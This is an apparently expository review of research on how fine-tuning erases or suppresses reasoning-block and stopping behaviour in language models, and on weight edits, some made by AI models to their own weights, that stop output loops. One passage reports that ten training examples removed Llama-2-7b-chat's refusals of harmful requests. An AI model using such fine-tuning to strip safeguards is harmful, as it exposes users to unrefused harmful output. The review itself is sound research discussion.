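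The 25-pass edit worked the same way with slightly different factors, and also weakened two variants of "Hmm". In the 10-pass session, a fault in Kundu's software prevented Claude from saving changes to the token vectors. Claude got a similar effect by altering eight large matrices in the last four layers, which is why that edit changed 18.5 million weights. The number of weights an edit changes is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes.

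Two quite different edits made the same model stop. Kundu found that the difference in activations between looping and finished answers was almost at right angles to the directions Claude had edited. Lowering the score of "Wait" at the output can interrupt a loop whatever its cause, so an edit that stops the loops does not by itself show where they start. Claude had also considered removing an internal direction, but decided against it because the difference it could measure mixed looping with ordinary reasoning and problem difficulty.

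### The temperature control

Part of Claude's edit does the same thing as a sampling setting. The final normalisation feeds only the output layer, so multiplying its weights by $s$ multiplies every token score $z$ by $s$. The program that picks the next token divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$\frac{s z}{T} = \frac{z}{T/s}$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $T = 0.6$, the edited model behaves like the original at a temperature of 1.0. The tests also used a presence penalty, which subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared, before the scores are divided by $T$. The edit therefore raises the effective penalty to $1.5/0.6 = 2.5$. For the 6,144-weight edit, where $s = 0.68$, the equivalent temperature is 0.88 and the effective penalty is 2.2.

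Kundu therefore tested the model with only the scaled normalisation. With a factor of 0.6, as in the 10-pass and 25-pass edits, the model scored 22.1% on MATH-500. The control for the 6,144-weight edit scored 20.9%. The next table splits that edit's gain, in percentage points, between the edit's two parts.

| Benchmark | Total gain | From the scaled normalisation alone | Added by the token changes |
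|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51.4 | 14.2 | 37.2 |
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 27.7 | 28.8 |
| IFEval | 32.1 | 30.0 | 2.0 |

Temperature accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval, where the remaining two points are within the margin of error. Changing the temperature without editing the weights would have produced most of the IFEval improvement.

A higher temperature helps less with mathematics. With the factor of 0.6 alone, only 27.7% of MATH-500 answers still looped, but 76.9% reached the token limit. The text of the answers shows that the extra randomness broke the exact repetition, but the model then rambled until the program cut it off. To reach an answer, it needed a higher probability of producing the closing tag.

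Astra's edits had no temperature component, but the 10-pass version still raised the IFEval score from 21.0% to 49.0%, even though its MATH-500 answers reached the limit 87% of the time. IFEval's requests probably need less reasoning than maths problems, so even a slight weakening of the loops may let the model finish. Either way, the unedited model can follow instructions much better than its IFEval score of 21% or 22% suggests.

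Kundu measured the token changes only on top of the scaled normalisation, so the control doesn't show their effect at the original temperature. Pushing the model towards the closing tag may also make its answers worse. Of the three edits, the 25-pass edit raised the tag's vector the most, by a factor of 1.3, and left the fewest answers at the limit, but it had the lowest accuracy among finished answers and the lowest IFEval score. This pattern could arise because the model closed its reasoning too early on some problems, or because it finished more of the hard ones.

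### Removing an obstacle or adding an ability

An edit could raise a benchmark score by making the model better at mathematics or by removing an obstacle to using the ability it already has. Both studies tried to distinguish these explanations by testing the method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. If the method could add mathematical ability, it should help this model too.

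Editing barely changed Gemma's MATH-500 score in the original study. It was 6.8% before editing and between 7.0% and 7.7% afterwards, depending on the number of passes. In the replication, Claude used 24 passes and settled on a pure temperature change, equivalent to sampling at 1.16 instead of 1.0. The score went from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The share of answers that reached the length limit fell from 4.6% to 2.0%, but it was already so low that reducing it could do little for the score.

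The Qwen edits themselves are stronger evidence that the repair removed an obstacle. Apart from rounding, three numbers describe the 6,144-weight edit completely, and they can't contain the knowledge needed to solve another half of the MATH-500 problems. The model must have had that ability already. Goedecke (2026) argued the same in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, the day after the original post appeared, saying that the model was not inherently bad at mathematics and that a capable human researcher could have made the repair.

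The two failures on Gemma do not show that edits can never add an ability. Gemma has about a third as many parameters as the Qwen model and answers without a separate reasoning stage, so it may have had little ability for any edit to bring out.

A higher score also doesn't show that the editing model understood the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that a model may find a successful edit by search, trying changes and keeping what works. This 2026 paper studies the harder case in which the editing model can't execute code or run the network. Claude had plenty of feedback in its sessions, with up to 20 rounds of practice problems. Whether it understood the weights or found the edit by search hardly matters to someone who only wants the small model to stop, but it affects how far the result will carry over to faults that are harder to recognise.

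Some evidence suggests that this approach won't yet work in many other cases. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave several language models 42 tasks in reading, repairing, writing or compressing networks. The best models could already read small networks and write working control programs, but they could not yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) notes that the original eight experiments also vary in strength, with some measured over thousands of trials and others based on three or four correct answers. The Qwen repair is among the better measured, and an independent replication now supports it. It may still be an unusually easy case, because the fault was visible in the text and changing the temperature already removed part of it.

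### A model that edited its own weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let Qwen3.5 models edit their own weights. Each model received its weights, its graded answers to practice problems and a summary of its failures, including how many answers ran out of tokens or ended in repetition. It could run code on the weights and use up to 20 forward passes to test an edit or read its activations. The software blocked gradients and training.

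It also refused changes to the final normalisation, the output layer and the token vectors, as well as any edit that merely rescaled a whole matrix. This ruled out Claude's method and left edits closer to Astra's. A built-in function could weaken what a matrix $W$ writes along a direction $u$ of length 1:

$$W' = W - \alpha\,uu^\top W$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the matrix writes nothing along $u$, and smaller values remove only a fraction.

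The best edit by the 27-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. Fewer answers ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model repeated one sentence 549 times before reaching the limit of 16,384 tokens, while the edited model answered correctly. An answer counted only if the reasoning ended within the limit, so better stopping probably explains much of the gain. The gain of 6.6 points was much smaller than the small Qwen model's, as expected for a model that already finished and solved most of its problems.

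That edit came from the last of eight sessions. In each session, the software tested the model's edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five sessions and submitted it in three, and two of the submitted edits brought a clear improvement. Every session started from the original weights, so later edits did not build on earlier ones, although Fan and colleagues present the sequence as a model that only gets better.

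The smaller models did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model tried several edits, which reduced its accuracy from 40–50% to zero in every test, and then withdrew them. The 9-billion-parameter model ran 18 tests but still submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-improve in this way emerges with model size. Their comparison uses only one such session for each smaller model, and those sessions had no final test on held-out problems. Under the same looser rules, the 27-billion-parameter model withdrew its edit in one session and gained only 1.1 points in another. Its advantage may come as much from discarding bad edits as from finding good ones.

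The score of 0% also leaves open whether the 9-billion-parameter model could no longer solve the problems or only failed to close its reasoning.

The same study shows that a very small change can disable a model completely. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one feed-forward output matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with random values 200 times as large as normal. The damaged copy solved none of the 200 test problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values in the copy were corrupt, found the matrix and wrote new values into the damaged rows without seeing the originals. The repaired copy solved 33% of the problems and recovered 83% of the original model's accuracy on six image benchmarks not used in the repair. Almost everything the copy had seemed to lose was still stored in the unedited weights.

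## Whether the lost behaviour is erased or only suppressed

A model that has stopped writing reasoning blocks may have had the behaviour erased, so that its weights no longer contain what it needs to reason in such blocks. The behaviour may instead be suppressed, with the ability still in the weights but other outputs now more likely. The two hypotheses predict different results on four tests.

| Test | If erased | If suppressed |
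|---|---|---|
| Speed of the loss | Probably slow | Can be very fast |
| Probe of the model's internal activations | Finds nothing useful | Still finds what the behaviour needs |
| Changed prompt or inserted opening token | Doesn't help | May bring the behaviour back |
| Brief retraining | No faster than for a model that never had the behaviour | Faster |

The last test is harder to interpret for an output format than for removed knowledge. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tests for removed knowledge by retraining the model on paragraphs about a concept that leave out the answers to the test questions, so any answers that return must still have been in the weights. A format can't be left out in this way, because examples that teach a model to open a reasoning block have to contain one. The only fair comparison is with a model that never had the format. If both models learn it equally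 fast, the test can't show whether any of the format survived.

### An artificial grammar with deleted rules

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the most precise measurements in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained a small transformer on an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what it had learned. A starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, which gives 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, much as one idea can be phrased in several ways. After a million training steps, they removed three of each symbol's expansions from the grammar and fine-tuned the model on sequences built from the other three.

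They measured what the model wrote separately from what it could still read. For writing, they counted how often its own sequences used a deleted rule. For reading, they replaced a kept rule in the input with a deleted one of the same meaning and compared the model's internal vectors:

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat h(x)\cdot \hat h(Rx)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $Rx$ is the altered one, and $\hat h$ is the standardised internal vector, which has $d$ entries. A value near 1 means the model treats the two versions as equivalent.

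The share of deleted rules in the model's output soon fell from one half to almost zero, but $q$ stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more steps. During that interval, the model could still use a deleted rule in its input to predict what came next. When $q$ eventually fell, those predictions got worse too.

Rules about neighbouring tokens disappeared first. When fine-tuning kept $k$ rules per symbol, the time to suppress a rule at level $\ell$ grew roughly as $k^{\ell/2}$, so with three rules kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it.

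### Why erasure takes longer

Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If the data keep pushing a weight in the same direction, the steps add up. If the push varies randomly from batch to batch, the steps partly cancel and the weight wanders. After $t$ steps, the distances are about

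$$D_{\text{steady}} = \eta t, \qquad D_{\text{random}} = \eta\sqrt{t}$$

At learning rate $\eta$, moving a weight by a distance $D$ takes $D/\eta$ steps if the updates all push in the same direction and $(D/\eta)^2$ steps if their directions are random. If consistent updates suppress a behaviour and random ones erase what produces it, a tenfold higher learning rate should bring suppression ten times sooner and erasure a hundred times sooner. Luo and colleagues found this pattern at three learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.0003. A higher learning rate therefore shortens the period in which a lost behaviour is only suppressed.

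A second experiment tested whether continued pressure against the deleted rules causes the erasure. The researchers dropped a token from the loss once it was about 3,000 times less likely than the model's top choice. The deleted rules stopped becoming rarer, but $q$ fell on the same schedule as before. This supports random wandering as the cause.

The researchers also retrained the model on the full grammar. When the rules had been suppressed but not yet erased, the model relearned those at the three upper levels faster than a new network learned them, but most of this advantage later vanished. A new network learned the lowest-level rules in very few steps, while the fine-tuned model always needed longer because it first had to undo the suppression. For a behaviour this simple, relearning speed is therefore a poor measure of what survived.

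Prompting didn't reverse the suppression. When the model was given the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it continued almost entirely with kept ones. A behaviour can therefore be suppressed rather than erased even when prompting doesn't bring it back.

### French sentences and Python formatting

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with natural language. They trained a transformer with about 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French almost disappeared from the model's output well before step 100, but the difference between real and shuffled French sentences in its internal vectors began to fade only after about step 100.

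The speed of relearning changed at about the same point. A model that resumed bilingual training from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately. Models that resumed from step 1,000 or later took much longer, almost as long as a model that had trained only on English. A parallel experiment with Turkish gave consistent results for suppression and internal change.

The gap is much narrower here than in the grammar. Those 100 steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, roughly ten times as much text as the short answers in each of Shi and colleagues' runs. But the bilingual model is about a hundredth the size of theirs, and the learning rate also matters, so the step count doesn't give a safe limit for other models.

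Luo and colleagues ran the experiment most closely related to output formats, using two released models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They rewrote 835,104 Python files in a single style, without changing what the programs do, and trained the models on them. One version of the training replaced tabs and other indentation widths with four spaces, and the other replaced two older string-formatting syntaxes with a modern one. The researchers then checked whether the models stopped writing the removed styles before losing the ability to process them.

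This happened only in some cases, so the experiment with the most realistic models gave the weakest support for two separate timescales. The experiment also looked at styles that the models had learned from ordinary code. A think tag or an end token may behave differently because it is a single special token.

### Abilities that came back

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance that leaves the knowledge intact. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

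To see what remained, they retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% at step 150 and was still 96% at the end of the second task. The retraining couldn't have taught the model the facts in the test, so they must have survived. But the retraining was substantial, using about 300,000 questions if each person's six facts gave one question each.

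Ten training examples reduced the score of Llama-2-7b-chat, a released model, on a safety test from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it to about 99%. The score counts only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that had newly learned to refuse everything would also score 100%. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the original behaviour was only suppressed.

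The second result is closer to a loss of format. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight tasks in sequence. After the fifth task, its scores on two earlier classification tasks were exactly zero. After the sixth, they rose to 62% and 42% without any further training on those two tasks. Even random guesses would normally score above zero, so the model had probably started answering in a form that the grader didn't accept.

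Training on one thing can hide another without destroying it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, traced a similar collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. When many new answers come from the same group, training pushes the model's internal vectors all the same way, towards that group. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the new answers now outscore them. Subtracting the shared shift from a small transformer's token scores removed the collapse and left only a slow, lasting decline.

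In OLMo 2 1B, a released language model, removing the strongest single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The old facts also partly recovered during further training, unless the new facts shared a pattern that kept helping the model predict the new answers.

Training on answers without reasoning resembles the case with no recovery, because every example rewards the model for skipping the reasoning. If the same mechanism applies, further training on such data wouldn't restore the reasoning block, but removing one direction from each weight change might. This prediction is by analogy, since Palit and colleagues studied only facts.

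Prompts can sometimes restore lost behaviour without retraining. Palit and colleagues credit Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan with showing in 2024 that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at holding back unrequested advice, but an explicit instruction to hold it back restored the behaviour in a test with 30 scenarios. The paper notes that outsiders can't tell which part of the training caused the change. Prompts don't always work. When Mendi and Bent asked their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to reason, its decisions got worse.

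### Direct tests on reasoning blocks

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested whether models still open a reasoning block after brief fine-tuning. The models were Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a pretrained-only model that can already reason well about maths, and versions of it with extra reasoning training. Sheikh gave each model 20 updates on 640 everyday instructions. Afterwards none of the models checked opened a reasoning block, and they solved only 22% to 34% of 221 problems from MATH-500.

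When Sheikh then supplied the opening tag, the pretrained-only model solved 95.6% of the problems, compared with 94.7% before the instruction training. A version that had seen 4,480 worked solutions once each scored 94.7%, compared with 94.6% before. After the instruction training, these models no longer started reasoning on their own, but they reasoned as accurately as before when given the tag.

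This is stronger evidence than the high accuracy that Twist and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B's surviving blocks, because supplying the tag makes the model start a block on every problem. The surviving blocks may have been mainly on easier problems.

The first few tokens of a reply can also determine whether a model uses its reasoning ability, even if nobody has fine-tuned it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) fixed the first two tokens of Olmo-3-7B's replies and multiplied its scores on five maths and coding benchmarks by 1.4 to 1.9. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that forgetting is reversible because a model's adaptation to a task often extends only to the first few tokens of its output.

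That explanation fails for Sheikh's "drilled" model, which was trained on 579 solutions nearly eight times each. After the instruction training, it solved only 59.3% of the problems even with the block opened. After training on puzzles with bare answers, it solved 22.5%. In the second case, 97% of its responses ended inside the reasoning block, and half were no longer than 103 tokens. It also lost more accuracy than the once-trained model, and adding "Wait" whenever it stopped early recovered only 6.5% of that extra loss.

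Brief retraining worked much better. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with the block opened. Each update used 32 examples of reasoning about new maths problems, except in the last column, where almost all the examples were about non-mathematical requests.

| Model and later training | No retraining | 1 update | 5 updates | 20 updates | 20 updates, almost no maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
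| Drilled, then everyday instructions | 59.3 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| Drilled, then bare answers | 22.5 | 51.0 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| Once-trained, then everyday instructions | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 | – |

The last column is the most informative. Examples with almost no mathematics couldn't have retaught the model to solve competition problems, so that ability must have survived. The retraining must also have fixed most of the early stopping, because a model that stops writing after a few lines can't solve 92% of the problems.

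The scores don't show whether the model had started opening blocks by itself again, since Sheikh supplied the tag in these tests too. They also count a correct boxed answer even if the block never closes. The mathematical ability was clearly only suppressed, but the model may have partly relearned the habit of opening and closing a block.

All the training used LoRA, and full fine-tuning might do more lasting damage. Supplying the tag also didn't work for every model. A 35-billion-parameter pretrained-only model from the same family fell from 96.0% to 48.1% after the instruction training, even with its block opened. Sheikh didn't test whether brief retraining would restore that model's performance.

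### End tokens and instructions

The evidence on end tokens is less direct. Retraining quickly corrected the tendency of Sheikh's drilled model to stop too early, but this doesn't show whether retraining would also fix a model that never stops. Li, Yuan and Xu didn't retrain their model with the masked end token. Small edits stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B's loops, but that model looped as released, so the edits didn't reverse an earlier weight change.

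Fast relearning wouldn't show whether the behaviour was erased or suppressed either. OLMo-2-1B learned to stop within a few hundred steps of its first instruction tuning, so a damaged model could relearn the end token quickly even if nothing had survived. A better test would be to probe whether the model's activations still distinguish a finished answer from an unfinished one. If they did, and the end token had only become less likely than a line break, that would suggest suppression.

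Stable MMLU scores alongside falling IFEval scores show that a model kept its knowledge, but not whether it kept the ability to follow instructions. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) provides less direct evidence, because it studies pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Instruction following was the first ability to decline, and it improved most when the researchers retrained the pruned models. Since pruning had permanently removed some of the weights, the retraining may have rebuilt the ability instead of uncovering a suppressed one.

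## Why some starting models keep these behaviours better than others

The same fine-tuning can disrupt reasoning blocks much more in one model than in another. After training on chemistry answers that had no reasoning block, Nemotron-7B still wrote a valid block for 99.4% of GSM8K problems, while Olmo-3-7B did so for only 44.9%. The two models differ in chat template, reasoning training and pretraining data, so this comparison alone doesn't show which difference matters.

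### Who opens the reasoning block

Olmo-3-7B's template inserts the opening think tag, whereas Qwen3-8B has to generate it. Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B sometimes omit the think block, so they probably had to generate the tag in these tests too, although DeepSeek has also released a template that inserts it for its distilled models.

The table shows how the blocks failed in the four models that Twist and colleagues fine-tuned on chemistry. Each cell gives the percentages of empty, missing and truncated blocks, in that order.

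| Model | Training format | Chemistry | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty block | 100, 0, 0 | 21.7, 0, 18.2 |
| | No block | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 3.1, 0.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | Empty block | 100, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| | No block | 0, 100, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B | Empty block | 14.5, 14.6, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| | No block | 0, 99.8, 0 | 0, 41.4, 0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Empty block | 1.6, 0, 36.9 | 0, 0, 20.3 |
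| | No block | 0, 0, 40.8 | 0, 0, 55.1 |

Olmo's blocks are never missing because the template always supplies the opening tag, but this doesn't explain why they are so rarely empty. In the empty-block format, every model is trained to close the block immediately after the opening tag. Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B did this in every chemistry answer, but Olmo did it in only 1.6% of them. Olmo can learn this behaviour to some extent, since it left 9.4% of its blocks empty on code.

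A tendency to leave blocks open before fine-tuning doesn't explain the difference either. At that stage, 16.4% of Olmo's chemistry outputs had truncated blocks, compared with 27.0% for both Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. The contrast between Olmo and the other models is also weaker outside chemistry. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B trained with empty blocks produced almost as many truncated blocks as empty ones.

### Olmo's two kinds of truncation

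Olmo's blocks were truncated because the model usually ran out of tokens on chemistry but stopped too early on GSM8K. The next table gives percentages of all outputs from one of the two training runs.

| Olmo-3-7B's training data | Chemistry: truncated | Chemistry: at the limit | GSM8K: truncated | GSM8K: at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 41.8 | 39.8 | 55.1 | 0.4 |
| Empty block | 39.1 | 37.1 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
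| Reasoning written by GPT-5-mini | 77.7 | 12.1 | 78.9 | 0.0 |

The result in the last row is the most puzzling, because those examples show the model where to close the block. After fine-tuning on the same data, the other three models produced valid blocks in at least 99.6% of their GSM8K outputs.

The training data alone can't explain Olmo's result, so the data must have interacted with something particular to Olmo. GPT-5-mini wrote only concise summaries of the reasoning, which could teach a model to stop early, but all four models trained on those summaries. GPT-5-mini also failed to produce usable reasoning for 266 of the 2,674 examples. Olmo trained on these without a reasoning block, but so did Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B.

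### How the model learned to reason

Twist and colleagues suggest that the cause may be Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning, which supervised fine-tuning might disrupt, but they stress that their experiments don't establish this. Olmo is the only one of the four models whose reasoning training relied on reinforcement learning. Llama-R1-8B and Nemotron-7B learned from supervised examples, and Qwen3-8B learned through distillation. But Olmo also has its own pretraining data and is the only one whose template is known to have opened the block in these tests, so comparing the four models can't show which of these differences is responsible.

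Results also vary among models that learned to reason through supervised training. Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B both learned from another model's worked examples. After chemistry training without a block, Nemotron still wrote valid blocks on nearly all GSM8K problems, while Llama did so on 58.6%. Nemotron comes from a Qwen2.5 model and wrote its blocks more reliably before the chemistry training.

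Sheikh's drilled and once-trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B-Base are a better-controlled comparison, because both saw a similar total number of worked solutions. After the same instruction training, the drilled version reasoned much less accurately than the once-trained one, so repeating a small set of examples seems to make reasoning more fragile than training on varied ones. This difference is in the quality of the reasoning; both versions lost the habit of opening a block.

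Reinforcement learning can also make a model mix reasoning into its answers. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a JetBrains coding model, one that reasons in a block and one that answers directly. During reinforcement learning, the direct version began to reason at length in its answers, without think tags. Its maths responses contained an average of 7.3 words typical of reasoning, such as "wait" and "actually". The average was 0.6 in the final training run, which reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many of these words. Rewarding correct answers therefore doesn't preserve a format by itself, and may weaken it.

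### Model size

A larger model might have more capacity to learn a new task without changing its old behaviour. Twist and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-14B is the cleanest test of this, because the two models share a template and both learned to reason through distillation. Qwen3-14B lost its chemistry blocks, as Qwen3-8B did. But it is less than twice the size, so the result is weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

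Sheikh's results are also evidence that larger models do not always keep these behaviours better. Supplying the opening tag restored reasoning in the 9-billion-parameter pretrained-only model but not in the 35-billion-parameter one.

Model size may matter more for closing a reasoning block than for opening one. When Kojic and colleagues tested the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B in May 2026, both often failed to close the block and kept reasoning indefinitely. Larger models in the same families closed it much more reliably. The team doesn't report rates, and it worked around the problem by ending every reasoning model's block after 32,000 tokens.

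Kojic and colleagues suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own outputs. This is plausible because a model that trains only on complete examples never has to recover from its own loops. But every Qwen3 model up to 14 billion parameters learned through distillation, so a lack of reinforcement learning can't explain why a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model would do worse than a 14-billion-parameter one. If the more reliable models were the flagships, they differed from the smallest models in both size and training, so either could explain their reliability.

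The AIME score of the reasoning version of the team's own model rose from 20.0% to 58.4% after reinforcement learning, which included a penalty for responses close to the length limit. Some of that gain may have come from finishing more answers, but we can't tell how much without a count of closed blocks.

Two other explanations fit the observation about small models. Pipis and colleagues found that small students loop when they can't learn their teacher's harder steps. This would affect a 4-billion-parameter model more than a larger one. Kojic and colleagues used greedy decoding, which also makes loops more likely.

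### Three small models with the same training

Shi and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models of similar size on the same questions and answers, with the same learning rate and number of training steps. The table shows their percentage scores before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model | Training subject | IFEval | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Technical | 70.8, 20.0 | 71, 36 | 73.7, 53.0 | 51.6, 34.4 |
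| | Biomedical | 70.8, 9.2 | 71, 26 | 73.7, 18.1 | 51.6, 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Technical | 80.8, 37.5 | 67, 62 | 66.3, 41.1 | 59.4, 31.3 |
| | Biomedical | 80.8, 47.5 | 67, 61 | 66.3, 50.7 | 59.4, 15.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Technical | 68.3, 23.3 | 69, 33 | 73.7, 44.8 | 56.3, 50.0 |
| | Biomedical | 68.3, 33.3 | 69, 28 | 73.7, 3.7 | 56.3, 20.3 |

Averaged over both subjects and all four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B lost 25 points, Phi-4-mini 37 and SmolLM3-3B 42. Qwen's smaller loss doesn't come from learning much less. Its accuracy on the biomedical facts rose by 18.6 points, compared with 20.9 for SmolLM3 and 26.0 for Phi. On the technical facts it gained 8.8 points, between the gains of the other two models.

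But no model held up on every task. Qwen lost only five or six points on maths, where the other two lost at least 35, but it lost 28 and 44 points on code. Phi lost just six points on code after the technical training. The ranking also changes with the training method. When Shi and colleagues used LoRA on the technical questions, Phi had the smallest average drop over five benchmarks, at 10.6 points, compared with 11.6 for Qwen and 14.9 for SmolLM3. Any claim that one model "forgets less" should therefore specify the task and the training method.

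SmolLM3 also picked up a formatting habit from a small part of its training data. One variant of the experiment added general instructions with answers from an existing dataset. Of the 1,920 answers to academic questions, 986 began with an empty reasoning block, even though SmolLM3's template had already placed one in the prompt. After this training, SmolLM3 assigned a probability of about 0.3 to opening another block at the start of its reply to MMLU questions, compared with almost zero for the starting model.

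The same variant lowered SmolLM3's MMLU scores by 18.2 and 12.3 points. The published average implies that the other two models lost only about 0.3 points. The stray tag doesn't directly explain SmolLM3's drop, because MMLU compares only the four answer options. For the same reason, the other models may have picked up the habit even though their MMLU scores held steady.

### Length of pretraining

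Developers often train small models on far more text than their size seems to require, because this makes them better without making them more expensive to run. The extra training may also make the weights more sensitive to later changes. Suppose someone adds random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight. For small noise, the expected rise in the loss $L$ is about

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+\delta)] - L(\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

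where $\delta$ is the noise and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Two models can have the same loss before the change and very different losses after it.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues instruction-tuned two checkpoints of OLMo-1B, one from after 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining and one from after 3 trillion. The checkpoint with more pretraining scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. In smaller models that the team trained from scratch, adding random noise to the weights also did more harm the longer the pretraining had lasted. The team calls this effect catastrophic overtraining and attributes it to a broad increase in sensitivity to any change in the weights.

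The real cause may be the learning rate rather than the amount of text. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found that the damage from rounding a model's weights to save memory grew mainly when the learning rate fell towards the end of pretraining, largely regardless of how much text the model had seen. Rounding differs from fine-tuning, so this doesn't refute Springer and colleagues. But later checkpoints from one training run have seen more text and usually also have a lower learning rate, so the two causes are hard to separate.

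Neither study counted reasoning blocks or end tokens, so a link between long pretraining and lost formats is still an extrapolation. Results from Shi and colleagues' three models don't support it. Developers report about 36 trillion tokens of pretraining for Qwen3, 11 trillion for SmolLM3 and 5 trillion for Phi-4-mini. If pretraining length were the deciding factor, Qwen3-4B should have lost the most, but it lost the least. The models differ in almost everything else too, so this shows only that other factors can outweigh pretraining length.

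### Chat and boxed answers in the pretraining data

Some pretrained-only models already behave much like chat models. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether several such models would answer maths questions or just continue the text. The Qwen2.5 models always answered, even without a chat template, while Llama and DeepSeek models needed a suitable template to do so reliably. The Qwen2.5-Math models also scored about 60% higher, in relative terms, without a template than with the usual prompt of four worked examples. The team guesses that Qwen's developers pretrained the models on questions joined directly to their answers, but outsiders can't check this because the data are not public.

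These models also seem to produce boxed answers readily. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any response that contained a boxed answer, correct or not. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Rewards that carried no information about correctness often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. The training can't have taught Qwen much mathematics, so it probably made an existing way of answering more frequent.

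A behaviour reinforced over trillions of tokens might well survive a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. That would fit Qwen3-4B's small losses on maths and Qwen3-8B's almost intact blocks on GSM8K after training without a block. It doesn't fit Qwen3-8B's complete loss of valid blocks on chemistry. Pretraining may have tied the behaviour to maths more than to other subjects, but nobody has tested this.

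Instruction data in pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model will answer questions. Kojic and colleagues added instruction data to the second phase of Mellum 2's pretraining, which began after about six trillion tokens. Before instruction tuning, the model still scored close to zero on the question-answering parts of RULER, a test of long inputs, where it wrote more questions in the same style instead of answering. It scored normally on the parts that required finding or combining information, so the team attributes the low scores to the format of the prompts rather than a lack of ability.

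Pretrained-only models also handle long outputs differently. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, measured the average uncertainty per token in outputs of different lengths:

$$r_n = \frac{H(Y_{1:n} \mid N=n,\, X=x)}{n}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the text $Y_{1:n}$ that a model writes for prompt $x$ when it stops after $n$ tokens. In pretrained-only models, $r_n$ tended to fall as outputs got longer, which means longer outputs were more predictable and redundant. Instruction tuning mostly weakened or reversed this pattern. If a weight change partly undoes instruction tuning, a model's long outputs might become redundant again, but Cheng and colleagues didn't study such changes.

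### Dependence on response templates

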